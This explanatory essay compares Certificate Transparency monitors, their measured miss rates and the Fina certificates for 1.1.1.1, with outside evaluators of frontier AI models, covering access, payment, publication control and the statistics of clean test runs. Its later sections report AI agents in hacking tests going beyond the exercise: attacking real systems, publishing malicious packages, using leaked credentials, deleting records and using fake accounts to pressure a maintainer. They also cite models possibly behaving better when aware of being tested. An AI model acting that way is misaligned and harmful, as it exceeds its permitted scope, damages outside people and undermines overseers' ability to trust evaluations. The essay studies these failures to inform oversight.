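| Monitor | Missed on at least one day | Because the monitor was late | For another known reason | Suspected bug or unknown | Never returned in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 80,841 (8.4%) | 80,841 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 95,527 (9.9%) | 75,258 | 0 | 20,269 | 19,939 |
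| Censys | 206,037 (21.4%) | 203,030 | 11 (unread log) | 2,996 | 3,007 |
| SSLMate | 310,078 (32.2%) | 65,365 | 244,713 (reported error) | 0 | 0 |
| Entrust | 621,520 (64.5%) | 76,999 | 466,828 (output limit) | 77,693 | 517,837 |
| Facebook | 633,605 (65.7%) | 38,862 | 0 | 594,743 | 384,560 |

crt.sh and SSLMate eventually returned everything. Most of SSLMate's misses came from internal errors, including one on a search for ondemand.com and another on a search for cisco.com, and each time the service told the user that it had failed. An owner who sees an error message knows to try again. The researchers found no bugs in SSLMate's service, which bears out Ayer's defence of it.

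Lateness accounts for nearly all of Censys's misses. Almost every late certificate turned up within two days at Google and SSLMate, six days at crt.sh and 15 days at Censys. At Entrust, some certificates took 51 days. The logs were much faster. When the researchers timed 24 of them in December 2022, 21 added new entries within about 20 minutes on average, and the slowest took two hours. An attacker's head start therefore depended much more on the monitor than on the 24 hours that a log may take.

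Entrust's service returned at most 5,000 results for a name, starting with the oldest. This limit affected only 22 domains but hid nearly half a million certificates. A false certificate is normally among the newest, so for a domain with more than 5,000 certificates, the limit hid the ones its owner most needed to see.

Facebook's monitor lost certificates when it split long results into pages. The researchers searched repeatedly for uol.com.br, which had 4,419 certificates. The number of results changed from one search to the next when they asked for pages of 1,000, but was stable when they asked for a single page of 5,000. They reported the fault in December 2019. Facebook fixed it in September 2020, but at the same time began returning only the oldest 10,000 results for each search. A search for microsoft.com then returned only expired certificates.

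Google fixed a parsing bug the researchers reported, but told them that its service was not a "monitor" as the CT standard defines the term and was unsuitable for deep security analysis. Censys confirmed one bug but did not answer a later report about other bugs, and Entrust did not reply. crt.sh did well in the trial, but in May 2022 it returned only 80 certificates for taobao.com, about 140 fewer than the researchers expected, and they found its operator's explanation unconvincing.

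The trial also offers some evidence on whether monitors fail independently. Most faults affected only one monitor. Censys, for example, could not parse most certificates whose domain names totalled more than 8,830 characters, while Entrust read only Google's logs and so missed all 35 certificates that were in none of them. Some faults affected more than one monitor, such as when Entrust and Facebook both rejected searches for a domain written entirely in a non-Latin script, including its ending. Google and Facebook both lost certificates in which the CA had replaced part of every name with a question mark. On 3 February 2020, somebody obtained a large number of short-lived certificates for wixsite.com, and none of the six monitors processed them in time. This was presumably innocent, but an attacker could do the same deliberately to delay every monitor at once.

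### Weaknesses in the method

A watcher can detect that one monitor has missed a certificate only if another has found it. If all six monitors miss it, the certificate never enters the pool, and the watcher reports that they agree. Comparing monitors therefore cannot measure how often redundancy fails completely.

Li and colleagues had already suggested a way around this. CAs would regularly issue many kinds of certificates for test domains and submit them to the logs, and an inspector would check whether and how quickly each monitor found them. The inspector would know in advance which certificates the monitors should find, as the researchers did with their 102 certificates. Google already tests logs by submitting its own entries, so the idea is practical. The tests would still cover only the kinds of certificates that the testers thought of.

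The voting rule creates a second weakness. Suppose an attacker writes a false certificate so that four of the six monitors mishandle it and the other two return it correctly. The watcher keeps the certificate while it is new, to allow time for slow monitors. If the four still haven't returned it when that time is up, the watcher discards it and records the two correct monitors as having returned an irrelevant certificate.

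In the 2020 trial, this did no visible harm. Of the 964,050 certificates, 665 had one or two votes. The watcher kept 571 because they were too new or too short-lived to judge. Another 52 were email certificates, which have no bearing on websites. The remaining 42 came only from Facebook, whose software had misread their dates by an hour around the start of daylight saving time, so they no longer matched the same certificates elsewhere. But these were all accidents, and an attacker would aim for the cases the rule gets wrong.

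The vote is also unnecessary in principle, since anyone can verify a certificate that only one monitor has returned. A watcher could check the signature, the log and the type of certificate instead of counting how many monitors agree.

The watcher matches on the same four fields that Ayer criticised, but the flaw probably made little difference in this trial. If a precertificate and its final certificate had named different issuers, the watcher would have recorded the precertificate as one that SSLMate never returned, and it recorded none. The result might be different on another sample of domains with other CAs.

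Finally, both groups tested searches, but many owners rely on alerts. A monitor could return a certificate to anyone who searched and still fail to email the owner. Sun and colleagues did not test alerts, but they think their method could extend to them.

### Who checks the watchers

A faulty or dishonest watcher could accuse a monitor falsely or keep quiet about a real fault. False accusations are fairly easy to deal with because most bugs are repeatable, so anyone who doubts a report can run the same search. If a monitor misbehaves only once, Sun and colleagues would want reports from several watchers and a person to investigate them.

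Their best answer is for the domain owner to run the watcher. Each time the owner searches one monitor, the watcher runs the same search on the others and compares the results. Checking one domain on six monitors took under three minutes and used about 1.2 megabytes of data. It was free, except that Censys and SSLMate charge for heavy use. Because the owner has a direct interest in the watcher working properly, no stranger needs to inspect it. The owner is also in effect using six monitors instead of one, which is probably more useful than learning which of the six is unreliable.

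Commercial monitors may not want to give away their results, so the researchers propose that each monitor answer with a Bloom filter, a compact string of bits that shows whether a certificate is likely to be in a set without listing the set. If the pooled filter contains a bit that the owner's monitor lacks, that monitor has missed a certificate. This would let watchers compare paid services, but only if the services agreed to take part.

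### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The studies describe what monitors might miss, while Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a real case. The certificates were in public logs, and Cloudflare, whose IP address they covered, was itself a monitor.

Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into internet addresses. Millions of devices use it. A device set up to encrypt its lookups connects to 1.1.1.1 and checks for a valid certificate for that address. An attacker who had a false certificate and could intercept the traffic could read the device's lookups and send it to the wrong servers.

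Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had been testing its systems and somebody had entered the wrong address. The certificates clearly looked like tests, since they named a fictional organisation, TEST D.D., and most of the domains they listed, such as test12.hr, did not exist. Fina said it had kept control of the private keys and destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this, but it found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

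Fina revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes of when they became valid, and another four after 19 to 42 days. It had still not revoked the other three at the beginning of September 2025. The oldest of those had been valid since 24 May.

All twelve certificates were in the public CT logs, but the first public report seems to have been a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Somebody reported the problem to Cloudflare on 2 September through HackerOne, a platform for security reports, and a second report followed early the next day. Cloudflare's staff misjudged both reports and reacted only when an email reached a public CT mailing list later on 3 September. They replied to it 34 minutes after it was sent.

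Cloudflare alerted Fina and Microsoft shortly after midday. That evening, Microsoft reported that it was blocking the certificates, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

Cloudflare runs logs and a monitor, so it had the expertise and the data to catch the certificates, and it had an obvious interest in protecting its own address. It gives three reasons for missing them. First, its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Second, Cloudflare receives so many legitimate certificates that its staff could not review the alerts by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Third, because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

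Only the first of these is a fault in the monitor's software, and none is a fault that a watcher looks for. Cloudflare used crt.sh to investigate the incident, so at least one monitor could display the certificates. A comparison of search results could have given crt.sh a perfect score throughout the months when nobody acted on the certificates it listed. Cloudflare owned and operated its own monitor, so it had an interest in making it work, but that did not prevent the failure either.

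Redundancy did work in the end, because an outsider noticed the certificates. They were unusually easy to recognize as false, since 1.1.1.1 is famous and an obscure Croatian CA had no evident reason to issue certificates for it. Most false certificates would be much harder for an outsider to recognize.

Cloudflare also calls the detection "a lucky one". Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did. Most software that looks up domain names does not demand proof that a certificate is in a log, so these certificates would have worked against devices that trusted Fina even if Fina had not logged them. An attacker who had thought about this would not have logged them, and no monitor could then have found them. Cloudflare says it will improve its alerts and its handling of reports, and it is working on bringing CT to lookup software.

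### The monitors in 2026

The monitors have changed a good deal since the 2020 trial. Google has suspended its search service. By the time Sun and colleagues published, Entrust was blocking automated queries, which made its monitor hard to inspect. Facebook's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring* describes a tool that offers searches and alerts to logged-in Facebook users.

crt.sh is still running, but with difficulty. In May 2026, Sectigo's *Revamping crt.sh* (2026) told users that the servers were constantly overworked and that copies of the database froze almost daily, for reasons its engineers had not identified. The last major overhaul had been in 2019. A month earlier, as users describe in *crt.sh PostgreSQL (5432) connection timeouts from multiple IPs* (2026), a network fault had cut some of them off for days. Slow processing has been a recurring problem. After losing data around the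 start of 2024, the service had about 357 million entries waiting, according to *Data loss/corruption, but database recovery in progress*. It cleared them within days. On another occasion, described in *Backlog on monitored logs ?*, Sectigo stopped reading two logs of the newer design, which no browser yet relied on, so that crt.sh could catch up with the rest.

These troubles matter beyond crt.sh's own users because researchers, CAs and even other monitors' staff use the free service to investigate incidents, as Cloudflare did. A contributor to *Crt.sh not updating*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, found it "a little scary" that such an important service could stop working or fall three weeks behind, and suggested that the ISRG run a second one.

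Cert Spotter appears to be in better shape. SSLMate reads every log that either Apple or Chrome accepts and tells both companies about any log it has trouble reading. In *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, Ayer describes finding, in a single week, 16 CAs whose certificates some or all major browsers would reject because the CAs had mishandled a routine change of logs. Any careful reader of the logs could recognise these mistakes, and certificate owners did not need to be Cert Spotter customers to benefit.

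Anyone can still become a monitor, as CT's designers intended, and new ones have also appeared. *Add CertObserver to the list of monitors* (Meller, 2026) announced one with free searches and paid alerts. CertObserver also does a log auditor's work by recalculating each log's Merkle root from the entries it has downloaded. Cloudflare has started building a public search page on its own data, and Report URI offers free monitoring of up to three domains, according to its documentation.

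Some monitors do not read every log. Aas announced that Let's Encrypt planned to shut its last old-format logs in February 2026, so a monitor needs software for the new format to read that organisation's logs. MerkleMap, a certificate search service, objects to the new format. It says in *Static Certificate Transparency* that it will not read any log that runs on Sunlight, one of the programs for operating new-format logs, because it considers such logs untrustworthy. A certificate recorded only in Sunlight logs will therefore not appear in MerkleMap's results, and a domain owner who searches there could easily be wrongly reassured by the empty result.

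Some recent failures have affected many monitors at once. *Wyvern 2025h2 and Sphinx 2025h2 get-entries outage* (Ayer, 2025) reported that two logs run by the CA DigiCert had refused most requests for their entries for at least a day while still accepting new certificates. The logs had issued SCTs for tens of millions of certificates that no monitor could read there. Because browsers require SCTs from more than one log, monitors could probably find most of these certificates elsewhere, but anyone depending on those two logs could not see them.

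Two months earlier, two of Sectigo's logs had been available less than 90% of the time. *Poor Availability of Sectigo Logs* (2025) records that crt.sh, which Sectigo also runs, temporarily fell more than 100 million entries behind on each log. SSLMate's monitor faced the same problem but kept up by spreading its requests over four IP addresses.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 comparison on the same scale, so the published miss rates describe services that have since closed, changed or been repaired. Repeating it would also be harder, because the watcher that Sun and colleagues released to the public supports only three monitors (crt.sh, Facebook's and SSLMate's). The original rule discarded anything that two or fewer monitors returned. Under that rule, the public watcher would keep an older certificate only if all three monitors had found it, so it could never show that one of them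 had lost it. Anyone running it now would have to lower the threshold or, better, check the certificate itself instead of counting how many monitors return it.

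## How AI evaluators differ from monitors: number, access, payment and possible damage

Anyone with enough storage and bandwidth can download the CT logs and start a monitor. An unreleased AI model runs on the developer's own computers, so an evaluator can examine it only if the developer agrees. Two of the conditions for relying on redundancy, open access and alarms that anyone can check, may therefore not hold for AI evaluators.

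### Who tested the newest models

Most public information about outside testing comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it ran most of the tests itself. It also let outside evaluators try several versions of the model, some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and considered their findings when deciding whether to launch it. The card has sections on outside testing of the model's ability to do AI research, the robustness of its cyber safeguards, and its resistance to hidden instructions planted in the material it reads. METR is the only outside evaluator Anthropic names in its summary on AI research, where the worry is that a model could greatly speed up the building of its successors.

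METR examined the same question for other Claude models. In June, it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). It looked at Mythos 5.1 for the September launch (METR, 2026) and gave Opus 5.5 five tests later that month (METR, 2026). The newest model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November with METR's summary of its observations from September (METR, 2026).

For hacking and related behaviour, the outside evaluator is often the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic reported AISI's tests of Opus 5 on simulated networks in July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers OpenAI's Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* mentions a second outside tester, Apollo Research, which measured how often the model falsified data. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card,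 lists a section on AISI's testing among those on alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend.

The published summaries name one outside organisation for each of these eight pairings of a model with a risk area: METR for four, AISI for three and Apollo for one. These counts are rough, because a developer may not credit everyone who helped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, for example, did not mention that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had contributed to a test of chemical and biological risk until Anthropic corrected the card two days after publication. Still, the public usually relies on one evaluator, like a domain owner with one monitor. The same few organisations also evaluate models from rival developers, so a blind spot in AISI's methods could affect what people believe about both Claude and GPT models.

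The evaluators' terms differ considerably. In exchange for sensitive information about OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing. It had accepted this condition for no other report on its website. METR's agreement with Anthropic is unpaid.

| Model | Evaluator and subject | Access | Control of the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR, catastrophic risks | Included sensitive company information | OpenAI had to approve it |
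| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR, AI research | Use of the model, with its reasoning visible, for 10 business days; scores on 212 benchmarks; a questionnaire; one staff interview | METR drafted it, Anthropic could edit it, METR signed off |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR, AI research | Use of the model for 10 business days | As for Mythos 5.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR, AI research | Use of the model; some company information | As for Mythos 5.1 |
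| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, unauthorised cyberattacks | Use before release with cyber filters off | AISI published its own report |

Naming an evaluator in a system card can suggest a broader endorsement than the evaluator gave. METR wrote that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds, and that the summary did not assess the model's alignment.

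Developers can also revise a system card after publishing it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and changed the alignment section six days later, adding, among other things, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It listed the changes, which is good practice. A CT log that altered an old entry would fail a consistency proof, but readers of a system card depend on the developer to tell them what has changed.

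### Access by permission

In September 2026, Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had tested earlier Claude models at several stages of development, with access to non-public versions and internal security information. Weeks before the launch, it had also published an embarrassing account of what Mythos 5 did during one of its tests. Ticong leaves open why Anthropic treated the newer model differently, and the refusal and the published account may be unrelated. A CA, by contrast, cannot shut out a monitor that has just caught it in a mistake, because the monitor can read the logs without the CA's permission.

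Even an evaluator with access may not see the version that the public will use. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that outside red-teaming it had arranged showed the final version blocking every serious bypass the testers had verified. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test that final version. It had to rely on OpenAI's account, much as a monitor would have to rely on a log operator's account of entries added since it last read the log.

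AI evaluation is therefore not open to everyone, at least before a model's release. New organisations can enter the field, but they cannot make a developer work with them. An outsider who suspects that METR or AISI missed something cannot simply repeat the evaluation the way a new monitor can reread the same log entries.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* measure how much evaluators can see for themselves rather than take on trust. At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, the evaluator mostly examines the properties of a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, the evaluator sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company.

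At the higher levels, evaluators make still fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything that matters. They could need access to the model's internals, its training, governance records and the company's use of computing power, as well as interviews with staff.

*Frontier AI Auditing* says AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and proposes research and pilot audits to make them workable at a reasonable cost. To rule out deception, an evaluator would have to establish that the developer had not secretly trained another model, substituted a safer model during the tests or withheld a bad result. It would have to do this without exposing the developer's trade secrets. Some of the methods for doing both are still new, such as having an AI system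 summarise records that are too sensitive to hand over.

METR's work on Claude shows that evaluators can depend on the developer for evidence, and that their access can increase. The 38 tasks METR gave Mythos 5 in June were not hard enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model was roughly in line with earlier trends, and Anthropic supplied a small amount of further evidence that supported this. In November, METR published a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information. Its Mythos 5.2 summary refers readers to that assessment for the broader picture. METR also had unusual access in 2025, when Anthropic asked it to comment on the company's own analysis of whether its models might engage in sabotage. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the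 draft both with and without redactions, so METR could see what readers would be missing.

### Choosing, paying and publishing

A domain owner pays a monitor for their own protection, so both want the monitor to find false certificates. An evaluator protects the public but needs the cooperation of the company it examines. If it hopes to test the company's next model, it has a reason to keep its criticism of the current one mild, even if nobody asks it to. Payment can make this conflict of interest worse, and a later section covers proposals to change who pays. The conflict can exist without payment too. METR takes no payment under its agreement with Anthropic, and AISI is a government body, but both still need developers to give them access.

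*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers usually grant such access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Control over publication can turn redundancy upside down. Suppose a model is dangerous and five independent evaluators would each miss the danger with probability 0.2. If all five publish, the chance that none of them reports it is only 0.00032, as with five monitors. But suppose the developer can commission all five privately and publish one favourable report. It then needs only one evaluator to miss the danger, and the probability of that is

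1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

With five evaluators, the developer now has a two-in-three chance of getting a clean report on a dangerous model, compared with one in five with a single evaluator. This is the extreme case, and nothing suggests that the developers named here have done it. In a milder version, a developer can openly choose the evaluator whose methods are least likely to find problems.

An evaluator's dependence on an AI developer can stay hidden for weeks, as it did with FrontierMath. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released this collection of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 to test AI models. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them; earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI then added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. In January 2025, after complaints, it explained that OpenAI had funded the work and had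 access to many of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI was holding back.

Epoch AI's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI conceded that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. None of this proves that the score was wrong, but people who read in December that o3 had excelled on an independent organisation's test did not know that OpenAI had paid for it, and they would have wanted to know that when judging the claim.

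### Alarms that outsiders cannot check

A monitor that finds a false certificate can hand it over, and the CA's signature proves where it came from. An evaluator's evidence is usually a transcript of what the model did, which is a text file that anyone could have written or edited. The developer could confirm that the transcript is genuine, but it has the most to lose. Other people cannot easily repeat the test, because they may lack access to the model version, tools and settings that the evaluator used.

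As with monitors, redundancy helps much less if one warning is not enough to prompt action. Suppose two independent evaluators each miss a dangerous model with probability 0.2. If a regulator cannot tell a sound warning from a mistaken one and acts only when both evaluators raise a warning, the model gets through whenever either misses it. This happens with probability 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, compared with 0.2 for a single evaluator.

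Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and argues that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed one of its risk thresholds. Any reader can judge whether 1.9 should count as crossing the threshold, but readers cannot check the estimate itself because METR worked from internal information they cannot see.

### The damage one bad checker can do

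A bad monitor can fail to report a false certificate or raise a false alarm. But it cannot leak secrets, because everything it reads is public, and reading a log does not put anyone's computer at risk.

If an evaluator wrongly clears a model, the mistake may affect everyone who uses the model or could be harmed by its users. An evaluator can also clear a model by giving an innocent explanation for its bad behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. It described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. It regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.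 An outside evaluator with a two-week deadline could easily make the same mistake.

An evaluator can also do damage by making a false accusation that outsiders cannot check. A domain owner can settle a monitor's false alarm by looking at its own records. A developer accused of building a deceptive model may have good evidence in its defence, but publishing that evidence could reveal confidential details of how the model works.

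Evaluators may hold the developer's trade secrets, working methods for getting around safeguards, and access to models with their filters turned off. A leak of any of these could directly help an attacker. The usual precaution is to let only a few people see the most sensitive material, which makes leaks less likely but also leaves fewer people able to notice an evaluator's mistakes.

Finally, testing can hurt people. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, and a fourth it found later, all happened in exercises built by one outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of what Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls a misconfiguration inside the third-party environment. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password or key leaked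 from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

A second checker was useful here even before it started work. Anthropic found the fourth incident, which its first search had missed, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation. METR's agreement initially runs for eight weeks and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information with METR.

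### AISI's test in July 2026

In a separate incident, the evaluator was AISI, which had deliberately switched on internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises on simulated networks, using seven models. Staff had turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

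AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI also acknowledged that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, had set up some of the tasks wrongly, and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been slow to reconsider. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely.

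Both organisations published fuller accounts in October. AISI (2026) investigated how far alignment failures had contributed to the incident, alongside its own security failures. The full investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the incident in simulation and added evidence to the simulation that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 such additions, though when asked directly it usually acknowledged that an attack would harm someone real. Anthropic analysed the incident independently, but the two groups shared and discussed their findings.

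According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models tested, but disagree on whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues thought this awareness might partly explain Opus 5.5's better behaviour, a problem covered in the next section.

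AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each could have been tempted to blame the other. They agreed that a few researchers from both organisations could read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. AISI is also giving METR access for an independent review. Outsiders had some evidence because the agents had left traces on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub confirmed that some of their actions had broken its rules. Most evaluations leave no such traces. If the agents had stayed inside the simulation, the public would have had to rely on what AISI and the developers reported.

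### What public testing can add

Once a model is on sale, checking it is more like CT because many more people can do it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, and anyone can use Fable. Researchers, competitors and customers can all test it and publish what they find without Anthropic editing it. If METR missed a problem that shows up in ordinary use, someone else has a good chance of finding it. Outsiders can also check the system card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a Norwegian research centre, compares the card's transparency and verifiability with those of earlier cards and of cards from OpenAI and Google.

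In April 2025, for example, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath and measured a score of about 10%, while OpenAI had announced about 25%. Both scores could be accurate, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the set of problems was also different. Epoch's score was still useful to customers because it came from the model they could buy.

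The public's access is limited, however. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so a tester who gets a refusal learns little about what the model could do if somebody bypassed them. Mythos has looser safeguards, but organisations have to apply to Anthropic for access, so the developer again chooses who may test it. The public also cannot test models that a company uses only internally. One of the four incidents in the partner's exercises involved an internal research model that Anthropic rated roughly as capable as Mythos 5.

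Public testing also begins only when the public is already exposed. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model within hours of a credible report, which is faster than some CAs have revoked a bad certificate. But it cannot take back instructions for a weapon that a user has already copied. The public is therefore a useful second check on faults such as false answers or poor performance, which many people will encounter and most can recover from. The few evaluators who saw the model before release may be the only people who could have warned in time of the dangers that lead developers to hold a model back.

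## Testing a model compared with reading a record

A logged certificate never changes, so two monitors can confirm that they read the same entry by comparing hashes of it. Evaluators can also hash an AI model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and the hash identifies that file as reliably as it would a certificate. But evaluators want to know what the model will do, and the weights only partly determine that.

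### What a hash of the weights leaves out

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as one underlying model, so they would presumably have the same hash. But their different safeguards make them respond differently to some requests, so an evaluator's finding about one may be wrong about the other.

Developers also test models in setups that their customers never get. For its system card on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Without them, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result is useful if the safeguards fail, but it doesn't measure how often the product refuses such requests.

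A model's score also depends on its settings. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on groups of simple questions and measured the share of groups in which a model answered every question correctly every time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% at high effort and 63.1% at low effort. On mathematical and rule-following questions, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1%.

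The instructions that a company adds to each conversation and the tools that the model can use also affect its behaviour. Even if two evaluators agreed on all of these, they could get different results, because a model's output is normally partly random. An evaluator therefore has to run the same model many times and estimate how often it fails, whereas a monitor needs to read a log entry only once.

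### What 1,000 clean runs show

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

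The evaluator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model fails in at most about 0.3% of runs. At that rate, the model would still fail 3,000 times in a million uses. For large numbers of runs, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
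| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A bound of 0.3% may be good enough if the failure is a wrong restaurant address. But if the failure is a working recipe for a weapon or an attack on a real company's computers, an evaluator would need millions of clean runs to rule out even a handful of cases. An evaluator with ten business days and a set of long software tasks can't complete that many.

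The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of a model's uses are long tasks with open internet access, and the model does something harmful in a fifth of those. That makes 2,000 harmful acts per million uses. An evaluator who tests only short conversations will see none of them, whether they run 1,000 tests or a million. Malicious users make the problem worse because they look for prompts on which the model fails, much as an attacker might craft a certificate to exploit a known bug in a monitor.

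Five evaluators with 1,000 clean runs each may seem to have 5,000 between them, which would lower the bound to 0.06%. But if they all use the same 1,000 prompts, and the model responds to each prompt in the same way every time, four of them have added nothing and the bound stays at 0.3%. Most cases lie somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use a standard correction for repeated measurements. If *r* is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt, the five evaluators have the equivalent of about

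5,000 / (1 + 4*r*)

independent runs. With *r* = 0.5, that is about 1,670 runs and a bound of roughly 0.18%. New prompts would tell them more than new evaluators with the old ones.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues' results show how much repeated runs can differ. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times. From the answers, they estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would get all 16 answers right if asked each question in a family four times.

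The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 tries right for only 85.8% of families on average. The last three columns below are calculated from the published scores and show what would happen if a model answered the same question four times.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 tries right | Four tries at one question: all right | All wrong | Mixed |
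|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 97.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 95.6% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 91.5% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 87.8% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 14.6% | 24.5% |

When asked each question four times, GPT-6.2 Astra almost always got it right every time or wrong every time. A second evaluator who gave it the same questions would learn very little. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, had mixed results on about a quarter of the questions, so an evaluator would learn more by repeating them.

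Changing a question slightly often affected the result more than asking it again. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions, and different models tended to fail on the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. Only 11 of the 324 answers to the other three questions were wrong. An evaluator who picked one of those three would have concluded that models handle this sort of problem well, and so would every other evaluator who copied the question.

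These failure rates are higher than ordinary users should expect, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and did not let the models use tools. Some of the failures were refusals, which lowered Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 percentage points. People make mistakes too, and a single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The pattern of failures matters more to evaluators than the rates, because it shows how a choice of prompts can lead to a common-cause failure.

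### When the tested model is not the one served

An AI developer could create the equivalent of a split view by giving evaluators one model and the public another. Meta came close to this in April 2025 with Llama 4. It entered a version of the model called Maverick in LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

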